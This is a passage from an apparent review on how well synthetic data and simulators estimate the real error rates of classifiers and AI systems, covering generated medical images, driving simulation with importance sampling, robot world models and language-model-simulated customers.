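The generator had a large advantage because it was trained on records from all these patients, including the 80% who supplied the reference. A tester with those records could have run the classifier on them directly. The experiment therefore supports a different use, in which a hospital that cannot release its records releases generated ones instead. It also shows that a generator can produce good training data but worse test data. With one generator, replacing real data with synthetic data changed AUROC by 0.003 when the data were used for training and by 0.019 when they were used for testing.

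*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer experiment, on chest X-rays. It kept 28,174 real images out of the training of both the generator and the classifier, and used them only as the reference. In the nine rarest groups by age, sex and race, the generated images had an average AUROC error of 0.023, compared with 0.074 for a small real test set with 6 to 47 images per group. In the nine most common groups, the real test set did better, with an error of 0.010 compared with 0.038 for the generated images. The bias-variance calculation predicts this crossover, but the experiment tested only one classifier.

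AUROC depends only on how the classifier ranks patients. The conditional test error also depends on the score threshold for reporting disease, and generated images were much less reliable for estimating this error. Ibrahim and colleagues measured how often the classifier reported no finding on an X-ray that showed disease. The rate estimated from CompDiff's images was off by 9.7 percentage points, and the rates from two other generators' images were off by 23.5 and 28.4. In a separate part of the study, two radiologists rated the images from the worst of the three as almost as realistic as CompDiff's (4.13 against 4.17 out of 5), so images can evidently look realistic to experts and still give a poor estimate of the error.

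Generated scans can also be too hard. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) tested a Covid-19 classifier on chest CT scans. Its accuracy was 99.6% on real images and 98.7% on generated ones, so the error measured on generated images was more than three times the error on real ones (1.3% versus 0.4%).

### Examples that are too easy or have the wrong labels

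Generated text has tended to be too easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two reading tests originally written by people. On DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities, GPT-4-Turbo scored 59.3 out of 100 on the human questions and 81.8 on the generated ones. Four other language models also scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated questions, so any advantage GPT-4-Turbo had on its own questions does not fully explain the problem.

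Wrong answers could not explain the difference, because Gill and colleagues had discarded invalid questions by hand and kept only those on which at least two of three people agreed about the answer. In a separate comparison, language researchers often preferred the generated questions because they followed the instructions more closely. Gill and colleagues suspect the generated questions lack the variety and creativity of human ones. The generated questions also changed the ranking of the models on CondaQA, a test about negation, where GPT-4o went from last of five to first. The samples were small, so chance may account for some of the reordering.

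That checking mattered because about 27% of the generated CondaQA questions and 11% of the DROP questions broke the rules for the test, even after repeated improvements to the prompts.

Images can have the wrong labels for simpler reasons. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) describes generators that received only the name of a category and produced a different object because the name had two meanings. Given the word "crane", a generator might produce a bird when the label refers to a machine. Adding a real image of the category to the input prevented such errors but made the results less varied.

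The label for the subgroup can be wrong too. In the CT study, a separate program identified the requested age group in only 33% to 37% of the generated scans, when guessing among the five groups would give 20%. A tester cannot assume that images requested as "over 80" represent patients over 80, although the low score may only mean that age is hard to read from a scan.

Even a few wrong labels can distort the measured error of a good classifier. If its true error is 2% and 5% of the generated labels are wrong at random, its measured error will be 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.8%. Most of those apparent mistakes would be correct answers. Having experts label a random sample of the generated images would reveal this problem, but not whether the images are as difficult as real ones.

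If a context has no real examples, a generator has to create them by combining features it learned from other contexts. CompDiff, which generates X-rays, can do this to some extent. Ibrahim and colleagues removed 16 combinations of age, sex and race, such as Asian men over 80, from its training data. It still produced convincing X-rays for these groups by combining what it had learned about each characteristic separately. They compared the generated images with real ones from the same groups, but did not test whether a classifier's error on the generated images matched its error on real patients.

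## How far can the error in a simulated context lie from the real error?

A simulator produces test situations from rules or models of the world, so it can create a context that has no real examples, such as a rail line that nobody has built. A tester can run a classifier in this simulated context millions of times and measure its error there, err_φ', almost exactly. The difference between err_φ' and the real error, err_φ, is called the simulation gap, and more runs do not shrink it.

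### Three parts of the gap

A test example starts with a situation, such as a pedestrian standing at a kerb at night. A sensor turns the situation into an input, such as a picture. The situation also determines the correct label, such as whether the pedestrian steps into the road. A simulator can get the situation, the input or the label wrong.

In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) built a highway simulation from recordings of drivers in Michigan. They kept only the records from dry roads, in daylight, at 72 to 144 km/h. Within those limits, the simulated speeds and distances between cars closely matched the recorded ones. But the simulation had no rain, darkness or traffic jams, so an error measured in it does not reflect those conditions.

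The same situation can also look different in a simulator than in reality. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) shows photographs of real streets beside images from CARLA, a driving simulator, and the two are easy to tell apart. A classifier that learned to recognise cars from photographs may do better or worse on rendered images.

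People may also respond differently in a simulation, which changes the correct labels. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' light-rail example, a volunteer in a headset might choose the train because it costs nothing and there is no job to be late for, but take the bus in real life. The simulated label would then be wrong even if the virtual station looked exactly like a real one.

Suppose a classifier predicts whether a pedestrian at the kerb will cross. In the simulator, 90% of pedestrians stand on lit streets, where the classifier's error is 1%, and the rest stand on unlit roads, where it is 10%. The simulated error is 1.9%. In reality, only half the pedestrians stand on lit streets, which raises the error to 5.5%. Real pictures are also grainier, which doubles both error rates and brings the total to 11%. Finally, real pedestrians hesitate more than simulated ones, and the error reaches 15%.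 Of the 13.1-point gap between the simulated and real errors, 3.6 points come from the mix of situations, 5.5 from the appearance of the pictures and 4 from how pedestrians respond.

These shares depend on the order of the corrections. Correcting appearance before situations would attribute 1.9 points to appearance and 7.2 to situations. The parts can also have opposite signs. If the simulated pedestrians were more erratic than real ones, their behaviour might add as much error as the clean pictures remove. The total gap would then be small for this classifier but could be large for the next version if it handles grain better.

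### The total variation bound

Let P be the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the real context, and P' the joint distribution in the simulated one. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set A of input-label pairs:

TV(P, P') = max |P(A) − P'(A)|.

Let M be the set of pairs that the classifier g gets wrong. Then err_φ is P(M) and err_φ' is P'(M). Since M is one of the sets that the maximum covers,

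|err_φ' − err_φ| ≤ TV(P, P').

The bound covers all three parts of the gap because P and P' include the labels. It holds for every classifier, but that generality often makes it useless.

Suppose a second program tries to tell real pictures from simulated ones, and let D be the set of pictures it calls simulated. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is

½·P'(D) + ½·(1 − P(D)) = ½ + ½·[P'(D) − P(D)].

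If the accuracy is 90%, the total variation distance is at least 0.8. For a classifier with an error of 5% in the simulated context, the bound then cannot rule out any real error up to 85%. At 99% accuracy, the distance is at least 0.98.

The difference that distinguishes simulated pictures from real ones may be harmless, like the logo on the delivery vans' pictures. If the faint grain of a real camera sensor separates the two kinds of picture perfectly, the distance is 1, even if the classifier ignores grain and has the same error in both contexts. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound of the same kind and call it uninformative in general for this reason.

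If the second program is only 50% accurate at telling the pictures apart, that would not prove that the gap is small. A better program might still separate them, and even identical pictures could come with different labels.

### Counting only the differences that matter

Mansour and colleagues replace total variation with what they call discrepancy distance. It depends on a set H of classifiers that a developer might consider. Any two of them, h and h', disagree on some share of the real inputs and some share of the simulated ones. The discrepancy is the largest difference between these shares over all pairs:

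disc(P, P') = max |P(h(X) ≠ h'(X)) − P'(h(X) ≠ h'(X))|.

The definition uses pairs of classifiers because nobody knows the correct labelling rule. If that rule belongs to H and is the same in both contexts, it is a possible h', and a classifier's error is how often it disagrees with the rule. The real and simulated errors of any classifier in H then differ by at most the discrepancy.

For example, suppose that every classifier in H labels a picture by whether its brightness exceeds some cut-off. Brightness is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in real pictures and from 0.1 to 1.1 in simulated ones. Only the real pictures have grain, so the total variation distance is 1. But two of these classifiers give different labels only to pictures whose brightness lies between their cut-offs, and the share of such pictures differs by at most 0.1 between the contexts. The discrepancy is therefore 0.1, and the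 real error is within 10 percentage points of the simulated one.

Most of this advantage disappears for large neural networks. If H includes both the program that separates real from simulated pictures with 90% accuracy and a classifier that always answers 0, the two disagree on exactly the pictures that the program calls simulated, so the discrepancy is also at least 0.8. To get a useful bound, the tester has to justify using a smaller H that still contains the correct labelling rule, or something close to it.

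Testers can estimate the discrepancy from unlabelled inputs, but they need many. With 10,000 pictures from each context, the 95% guarantee of Mansour and colleagues adds almost 9 percentage points to the measured discrepancy, plus an allowance for the richness of H. Testers cannot make this estimate for a rail line that does not exist, because there are no real inputs to compare with the simulated ones.

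They also give a bound for contexts with different correct labels. The real error of h is at most the sum of

- the lowest real error of any classifier in H,
- the share of simulated inputs on which h disagrees with the best classifier for the simulation,
- the discrepancy, and
- the share of simulated inputs on which the best classifiers for the simulation and for reality disagree.

If these four terms are 1%, 4%, 10% and 3%, the real error is at most their sum, 18%. Calculating the 1% and the 3% requires knowing which classifier is best in reality, so we again need real labels.

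Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' "hypothesis loss function" compares a function's average output in the two contexts. It resembles the discrepancy but can miss mistakes. For example, a classifier could answer "will cross" for 30% of pictures in both contexts while being wrong on 2% of the simulated pictures and 20% of the real ones.

The two measures are the same if each function in the hypothesis loss is 1 where some pair of classifiers disagrees and 0 elsewhere. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use bounded continuous functions instead. If all such functions are included, the loss is zero only if the distributions are identical, but it is then as sensitive to harmless grain as total variation. They also assume that designers can calculate the loss, although only the mean and variance of the real distribution are assumed to be known.

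### Errors that build up over many steps

A classifier that labels separate pictures does not affect which picture comes next, but when a system acts, a small simulator error can lead to a different series of events. Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, derive a bound for systems that act and compare a simulation with one real attempt at the same task.

In October 2026, Ahmed and Khalil had the language model GPT-6.1 Sol manage two human workers in Cairo over chat for five shifts. The model had 7,000 Egyptian pounds to build as many USB desk lamps as it could, and it built two. Ahmed and Khalil used the transcripts to build Memphis, a simulation of the first two shifts in which another instance of the model plays the workers, the shops and the rest of the city.

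Let ε_t be the simulator's error at step t. This is the total variation distance between what could happen next in reality and what could happen next in the simulation, given everything so far and the agent's latest action. If the score lies between 0 and R, then

|average real score − average simulated score| ≤ R·Σ E[ε_t],

where E means the average over what the agent would experience in the real world.

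The proof compares the real and simulated cities from the same starting point. While their histories agree, the agent behaves the same way in both. The random events in the two cities can be paired so that histories that have agreed so far still agree after step t with probability 1 − ε_t. Once the histories differ, the final scores can differ by at most R. Adding up the chances of a split at each step and multiplying by R gives the bound. With a single step and a score of 1 for a mistake, it reduces to the total variation bound for a classifier.

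The requirement is strict for long tasks. A Memphis trial with GPT-6.1 Sol as the agent took between 137 and 255 calls to the model that plays the city. Over 200 steps, an average error of 0.1% per step allows the real and simulated scores to differ by up to 20% of the maximum. At 0.5% per step, the bound allows any difference. Ahmed and Khalil do not estimate the step errors, so they have no numerical guarantee for Memphis.

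The bound is more useful as a guide to where a simulator must be accurate. An error of 50% in the behaviour of one shop adds only 0.5% of the maximum score to the bound if the agent visits that shop once in 100 trials. The same error matters much more for an agent that always goes there, so a simulator that is accurate enough for one system may not be for another that behaves differently. Ahmed and Khalil therefore built the simulation from the model's own real attempt, which covered situations that the model tends to reach.

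They divide the simulator's error by its source:

- **Bias** is any departure by the simulating model from the facts it was given. The real workers made about 0.45 and 0.76 mistakes per hour, such as misreading an instruction. When the model chose the workers' mistakes itself, it produced only late reports and detours of a few minutes. Ahmed and Khalil fixed this by having a separate program draw the mistakes at random.
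- **Estimation error** comes from having few observations. Real technicians missed a promised time in 3 of 5 cases, which gives a 90% interval of 27% to 85% for the true rate. Narrowing it to 10 points either side would take about 65 cases, or 13 more projects like this one.
- **Coverage error** concerns things the workers never saw, such as the stock of a shop they did not visit. The simulation draws these from plausible ranges. None of Ahmed and Khalil's checks measures this error.

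In the simulation, GPT-6.1 Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp over five trials (4, 0, 0, 1 and 0). The real attempt yielded two lamps, but it lasted five shifts at the model's maximum reasoning effort, while the simulated trials lasted two shifts at medium effort. After two real shifts, the model had no lamp. A one-page hint about where to buy parts raised the simulated average to 9.2 lamps, but nobody has tried the hint in Cairo.

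Ahmed and Khalil also compared the real and simulated rates of eight kinds of setback. The 90% intervals overlapped for six of them. This is weak evidence of agreement because some real rates come from as few as two cases, which makes their intervals very wide. All 44 long car rides in the simulation ran late, compared with 4 of 6 in reality.

The comparison also revealed a mistake in the facts supplied to the simulator. Those facts described only one technician as unreliable, so the technicians who did the wiring in the simulation kept all 20 of their promised times. Audits that checked the simulation against the same facts could not detect the mistake. With the hint, correcting it would mean about 0.04 fewer lamps per trial if delays lasted up to an hour, but between 1.2 and 2.3 fewer if they lasted two hours on the day of collection.

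The model repeated some of its real mistakes in the simulation, such as buying too few lamp stands. Ahmed and Khalil attribute this partly to their design, which made stands scarce because the real workers had found them scarce. They say they have no evidence that scores in Memphis predict results with real workers.

### Oversampling rare errors

A simulator produces many examples cheaply and also lets the tester set probabilities whose exact values are unknown on a real road, such as the chance that a car will cut in at a given moment. The tester can raise that chance and then correct the result with importance weights that contain no estimation error.

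Suppose a car cuts in during one normal run in 10,000, and the system crashes in a tenth of those runs and in no others. The true crash rate is 1 in 100,000, so it takes 100,000 normal runs on average to see one crash. If the tester makes a car cut in during half the runs, 1,000 runs will produce about 50 crashes. The tester then weights each crash by the normal cut-in rate divided by the simulated one, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate.

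The hard part is choosing the altered probabilities. The ideal choice would produce only crashes, in their normal proportions, so a single run would give the exact answer. But calculating the weights would require already knowing the crash rate. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond exponential tilting* that a poor choice can make the estimate less precise than normal sampling would, or even give it infinite variance.

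A tester who only wants to find failures can leave out the weights. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck system by adding errors to its estimate of another vehicle's position. In 2,000 ordinary runs, the truck never collided. One search method caused collisions in about 95% of 300 runs and another in about 3%. The second method's collisions were more varied and required less unusual sensor errors. Both methods searched for harmful errors, so neither percentage estimates how often the truck would collide in ordinary driving. Even a weighted result would depend on the assumed sensor errors, which the researchers based on a safety requirement instead of measurements of a real sensor.

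### Replacing the camera with a model of its errors

Innes and Ramamoorthy combined oversampling with a perception error model, which avoids the problem of unrealistic simulated pictures. The model predicts how often a recognition program will fail in a given situation, without running the program on any pictures. The simulator then only has to represent the situation accurately, and the model determines at random, based on the predicted failure rate, whether the program notices the obstacle.

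The researchers started with a program that finds vehicles and other obstacles in photographs of real traffic. For each of 37,498 obstacles, they recorded whether the program found it, and the obstacle's type, position, angle and how much of it was hidden. They trained a small neural network to predict the chance of detection from these properties. In the simulator, a car followed another at 70 km/h from 15 metres behind. When the front car stopped, the car behind had to detect it and brake. The researchers counted any distance under 2 metres between the cars as a crash.

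A crash required a long series of missed detections. In the researchers' example, a system that is right 99% of the time crashes only if it misses an obstacle in 20 pictures in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 1 in 10⁴⁰. In their own test, 10,000 ordinary runs produced no crashes.

Lowering the chance of detection to 50% throughout caused 77 crashes in 100 runs, but the weighted estimate was useless because a few runs with enormous weights determined it. The estimate was 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ with 100 runs and about 18,000 times higher with 1,000.

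Innes and Ramamoorthy then adjusted the chance of detection in ten stages of 100 runs each, using the most dangerous runs from each stage to set the probabilities for the next. The final version left that chance almost unchanged when the cars were far apart and lowered it only as they came close. It produced 52 crashes in 100 runs and an estimated crash probability of 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a standard error of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. There was no correct value to compare this estimate with, because ordinary simulation would take far too long.

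One crash in 200 trillion runs is not a believable figure for a real car. Given the cars' positions, the simulation draws each detection independently, but real misses often have a cause that persists from one detection to the next. If low sun blinded the camera throughout one braking manoeuvre in a million, the crash probability would be at least 200 million times the estimate. The researchers acknowledge that their model leaves out weather and time of day, and that it cannot represent false alarms. The model avoids the problem of rendered pictures only if the recorded facts include whatever makes the program fail.

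### An accelerated driving test

Traffic is harder to oversample because many vehicles make decisions many times a minute. The weight of a run is the product of the probability ratios for all the altered decisions, so altering many decisions makes the weights very unequal. In their highway study, Feng and colleagues changed only the decisions of the most dangerous nearby vehicle at critical moments and left everything else normal.

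In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when a vehicle in the simulation should make a dangerous move, and with what probability. Crashes are so rare that ordinary training failed, so the researchers discarded the more than 99% of moments when no crash was near and trained the network on the rest.

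In the basic test, a simulated self-driving car travelled 400 metres along a two-lane highway. It crashed in about one in 6 million tests in normal traffic (a rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷) and in 0.32% of tests in the altered traffic, about 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the altered-traffic results agreed with those from normal traffic, both overall and for each type of crash.

Estimating the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence took 190 million normal tests or an average of 91,000 altered ones, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction in tests is smaller than the increase in crashes because the crashes had unequal weights. With equal weights, about 9,400 altered tests would have been enough.

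Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks while feeding simulated traffic into its software. They reached the same relative precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Using a real car avoids errors in modelling the vehicle, but the other drivers are still simulated.

All these results are exact only for the simulated world. Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased because its average equals the crash rate in their normal simulated traffic. Whether that rate applies to a real highway depends on how closely the simulated drivers resemble real ones. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) describe a method that produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling, but they write that the resulting probability is meaningful only to the extent that testers can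 estimate the behaviour of real traffic.

The distinction matters more as simulated crash rates come to be used in official assessments. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose this kind of accelerated test as part of an independent safety assessment before self-driving cars are deployed in large numbers. Even a narrow confidence interval from such a test accounts only for the limited number of runs, not for the simulation gap.

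Known probabilities make it easier to correct the part of the gap that comes from how often a situation occurs. If new recordings show that real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones, the tester in the earlier example can double the weights of the saved cut-in runs and get the new crash rate, 2 in 100,000, without running the simulator again. Reweighting does not help if real drivers cut in more sharply than any simulated driver, because no saved run shows how the system would respond.

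## How well have simulated tests predicted real results?

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues proposed replacing a real context φ with an easily sampled virtual one, φ'. Four of them had already tried a version of this idea in a study of office lighting. In *Improving Prediction Accuracy in Building Performance Models Using Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, Chokwitthaya, Collier and colleagues (2019) tried to predict when people in a planned office would switch on the light. Designers need such predictions to estimate a building's energy use, but the usual models describe people in other buildings.

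### Light switches in a virtual office

The virtual data came from an earlier experiment in a simulated one-person office. The experiment produced 180 data points, each recording an event, such as arriving at work or returning from a short break, along with the light levels and the person's lighting choice. Because 180 data points are very few for training a neural network, Chokwitthaya and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model and used it to generate more events. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence through a state that changes from step to step with fixed probabilities. Here the state was whether the light was on, and the probability of each combination of brightness and occupancy depended on that state.

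They then merged the enlarged virtual data with an older model, which gives the probability that someone switches on the light at a given desk brightness. For this they used a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator produced new predictions from the virtual data and the older model's predictions. They trained the discriminator to distinguish these from a target, a formula from a separate study of real single-person offices, and trained the generator to make that harder.

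They did this twice, each time with a different older model. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average distance between a predicted probability and the target.

| Source of the prediction | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged model | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Older model | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Virtual data | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The merged model appears much better because it learned to imitate the same target that the researchers used to score it. Anyone who has the target formula can use it directly and get an error of zero. The virtual data, which didn't have this advantage, were hardly closer to the target than the older model in one experiment and further from it in the other. The study therefore gives no evidence that behaviour in the virtual office predicts behaviour in a real one.

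The target in the first experiment is also odd, because the constants printed in the paper give the same 88% probability of switching on the light at 200 lux, which the study counts as dark, and at 700 lux, which it counts as bright. A model that didn't use the light level could have scored almost perfectly.

A better test would compare people's choices in a virtual office with their choices in the corresponding real office. According to Chokwitthaya and colleagues, the study that supplied their virtual data made this comparison and found good agreement, but they give no figures.

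### Correct rankings and correct error rates

Like estimates from unlabelled data, a simulation can rank classifiers correctly and still get their error rates wrong. If three classifiers have real error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% and simulated rates of 2%, 12% and 22%, the correlation between the two sets of rates is 1, but every simulated rate is 8 percentage points too low.

A simulated test can match the real error rate without predicting which situations cause the errors. For example, a system might fail in three of ten situations in simulation and in a different three of the ten in reality. The simulated error rate would then be right for that mix of situations but probably wrong for any other, and restricting the context changes the mix.

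### Driving tests on a small track

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports matching tests on a small physical car and a simulated copy of it. The car had to stay in its lane on an indoor track and avoid two obstacles. One driving system was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The other located obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path around them.

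The easy track had obstacles on straight stretches, while the hard track had them in a bend and just after it. A third track was in a room that was not in the camera system's training data. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. In the mixed-reality tests, the physical car drove on the real track while software inserted virtual objects into its sensor data.

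| System and track | Real | Simulated | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth sensor, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Over all 29 runs, the failure rate was 24% in reality and 17% in simulation, but the failures occurred in different tests. All five simulated failures came from one test that the real car always passed, and all seven real failures came from other tests. Simulation also ranked the two systems wrongly on the hard track, where the camera system did better than the other in reality but worse in simulation.

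The samples are small. If the true failure rates were equal, a difference as large as 4 in 8 against 0 in 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one as large as 5 in 5 against 0 in 5 would occur less than 1% of the time.

Lambertenghi and colleagues traced the depth-sensor failures to perception. When they gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles, the car completed all eight hard runs both in reality and in simulation. The simulated car also moved inaccurately, travelling 30% further than the real car with the same throttle commands and making left turns with a radius 45% too small. These large physical errors made no difference in failures once the obstacle positions were right, whereas an unrealistic sensor can reverse a test result.

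Using the physical car with fully simulated sensor data did not solve the problem, since the camera system still failed all five hard runs. Mixed reality reproduced the number of failures in every test, though some lane departures happened at slightly different places. It is a promising way to test dangerous obstacles without endangering anyone, but it requires a real vehicle in a real place, so it cannot be used to test a context that does not exist yet. The experiment also used a slow toy-sized car indoors, so its failure rates are weak evidence of how often a full-size car would fail on a road.

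### Checking simulated failures on a road or in another simulator

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports tests with a full-size vehicle on a closed road. The researchers recreated two situations that their software had generated to be dangerous and ran each 15 times. When a pedestrian stepped out from a hidden spot, the vehicle failed to react in time in 11 runs. When a scooter accelerated towards the vehicle during a left turn, the vehicle failed to change course in 9 runs. It failed even though the researchers had limited its speed for safety.

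This is good evidence that the software had found real weaknesses. It doesn't show that simulated failure rates are accurate, which would require running the same vehicle through the same two situations in simulation. Recreating in real tests only the situations that look dangerous in a simulator can expose false alarms, but it cannot find situations that are harmless in the simulator and dangerous on the road.

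Few driving studies connect a simulator's realism to its test results. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measured the gap between simulation and reality or tried to reduce it. Only 61 used measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle physics and safety outcomes. A study that measures only image realism cannot show whether more realistic images make the test results more accurate.

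Since real trials are expensive, some researchers compare simulators with each other instead. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three simulators it uses. This removes failures caused by a quirk of one simulator. This check does not help if all three share a flaw, such as overly clean images, and it cannot find failures that the simulators missed.

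*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between simulators to save time. The method runs a sample of driving situations in both a simple and a detailed simulator, then trains a classifier to predict from a situation's details, such as the car's speed, whether the two results will agree. The search for failures then uses the simple simulator where agreement is likely and the detailed one elsewhere. In the same amount of time, this found on average 2.1 times as many failures, confirmed in the detailed simulator, as using the detailed simulator alone.

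Sorokin and colleagues are most concerned about failures that occur only in the detailed simulator, because a search that relied on the simple one would miss them. But the detailed simulator stands in for reality in this experiment, so the results don't show how well simulation predicts failures on real roads. A tester could in principle train the same kind of classifier to predict where simulation and reality agree, but this would require testing many situations in both, and the tester lacks the real results.

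### Robots in generated video

A robot policy is a program that chooses a robot's movements, usually from camera images and an instruction such as "put the banana in the box". Its error rate is the share of attempts that fail. Measuring this rate is slow because someone has to put the objects back after every attempt.

SIMPLER, a project from 2024, addressed this by building simulated copies of common real test scenes and comparing how policies performed in both. It also introduced a measure of ranking errors that later studies have adopted, called mean maximum rank violation. For two policies i and j with real success rates Rᵢ and Rⱼ,

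violation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulation puts them in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise.

The measure takes each policy's largest violation and averages these over all policies. Swapping two nearly equal policies raises the average only slightly, and overestimating every success rate by 20 points in simulation doesn't raise it at all.

Many recent studies replace the hand-built simulator with a world model, a neural network trained on video that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each movement. The closest published agreement is in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which compared six policies over the same 90 sessions each, in reality and in a world model. The language model GPT-5 judged success from the generated videos. The correlation between real and predicted success rates was 0.983. The rank violation was 0.002, so with six policies, any two in the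 wrong order had real success rates within about 1.5 percentage points of each other.

This test was easier for the world model than replacing the robot altogether. The model received the first picture of each session and the policy's whole sequence of movements, apparently taken from the real run, and had to predict the result. In a full simulation, the policy would choose each movement in response to the generated pictures, and small errors could build up.

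*ProWorld* (2026) let policies respond to the generated pictures. Across three policies and four tasks, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.95. That is encouraging, but correlations that combine policies and tasks can be misleading, because tasks that are hard in reality tend to be hard in simulation too. Suppose policy A really succeeds 20% of the time on a hard task and 80% on an easy one, while policy B succeeds 30% and 90% of the time. If a simulator estimates 30% and 90% for A and 20% and 80% for B, it ranks the policies wrongly on both tasks, but its estimates still have a correlation of 0.95 with the real rates.

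Success rates in world models are often too high. A generated video may show the robot lifting an object that its gripper missed, and the judge then counts a failure as a success. *ProWorld* adds simulated failures to the training data to make this less common. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared three policies on three tasks and found that the tasks were easier in both world models it tested than in reality. The better world model still tracked the policies' relative performance fairly well, so it was more useful for choosing a policy than for estimating how often one would fail.

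Part of the disagreement comes from the small number of real trials. *Persistent Robot World Models* used five real attempts for each policy and task. *PlayWorld* (2026) used 20 real attempts and 50 simulated ones per policy, and reports a correlation of 0.88. A success rate measured on 20 attempts has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so even a perfect simulator would not reach a correlation of 1.

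A correlation also doesn't show how large the gap in success rates is. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured this gap for 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty. Its world model was off by an average of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for an earlier model. Its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled, leaving an overall bias of 0.4 points. But the reference was a conventional simulator, not a real robot, so the gap from real results could be larger.

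Simulated tests can also rank policies wrongly, sometimes because of a technical setting. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ran three policies on 17 tasks inside five world models and compared the results with published success rates from a real robot. These world models generate pictures by refining them over several steps, and using fewer steps saves time. With only two steps, the models trained just to reconstruct pictures ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real order. Models that were also trained to make their internal summaries predictable over time kept the right order.

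Simulated tests that predicted real results well for old policies may not do so for new ones, which are the ones developers most want to test. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model adjusted to familiar policies may misrank a policy that gets into unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the model. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) concludes that the field's predicted success rates do not always match real ones but are useful for comparing policies.

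### Customers played by language models

Developers often test customer-service AI agents by having a language model play the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, checked this practice on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for airlines and online shops. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks, then repeated the tasks with 31 language models in that role. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

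The agent failed to complete 36.4% of the tasks with human customers. It did better when most of the general-purpose language models played the customer, and with the most favourable model it failed only 22.2%. Because the experiment included only one agent, it tests how well simulation predicts an error rate, but not how well it predicts the ranking of agents.

Simulated customers were easier to deal with than real ones. GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. Many models also volunteered order numbers and other details that people gave only when asked. Memphis, the simulated Cairo, had a similar problem at first because its workers made too few mistakes.

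Making simulated customers sound more human did not make the results more accurate. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. Its politeness moved closer to the human level, but the gap between success rates with simulated and real customers, averaged across levels of task difficulty, grew from 18 to 29 points in a trial of 50 tasks. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 resembled people more than GPT-4o did on the paper's overall index, but its gap was 17 points, compared with about 10 for GPT-4o. Different groups of people differed from each other by about 8 points, so GPT-4o's gap was close to the smallest that could be expected.

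The human customers also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check, which tests whether the final database matches the expected one. They considered the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that the check marked as failures. A simulation that reproduced the automatic error rate perfectly would still give a poor estimate of how often customers leave dissatisfied.

### When the average is right and the groups are wrong

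In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran the τ-bench shop tasks five times each, with GPT-4o as the agent and a simulated customer. They then chose 18 tasks: three that the agent had completed in none of the five runs, three that it had completed in one, and so on up to all five. The average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50% by design.

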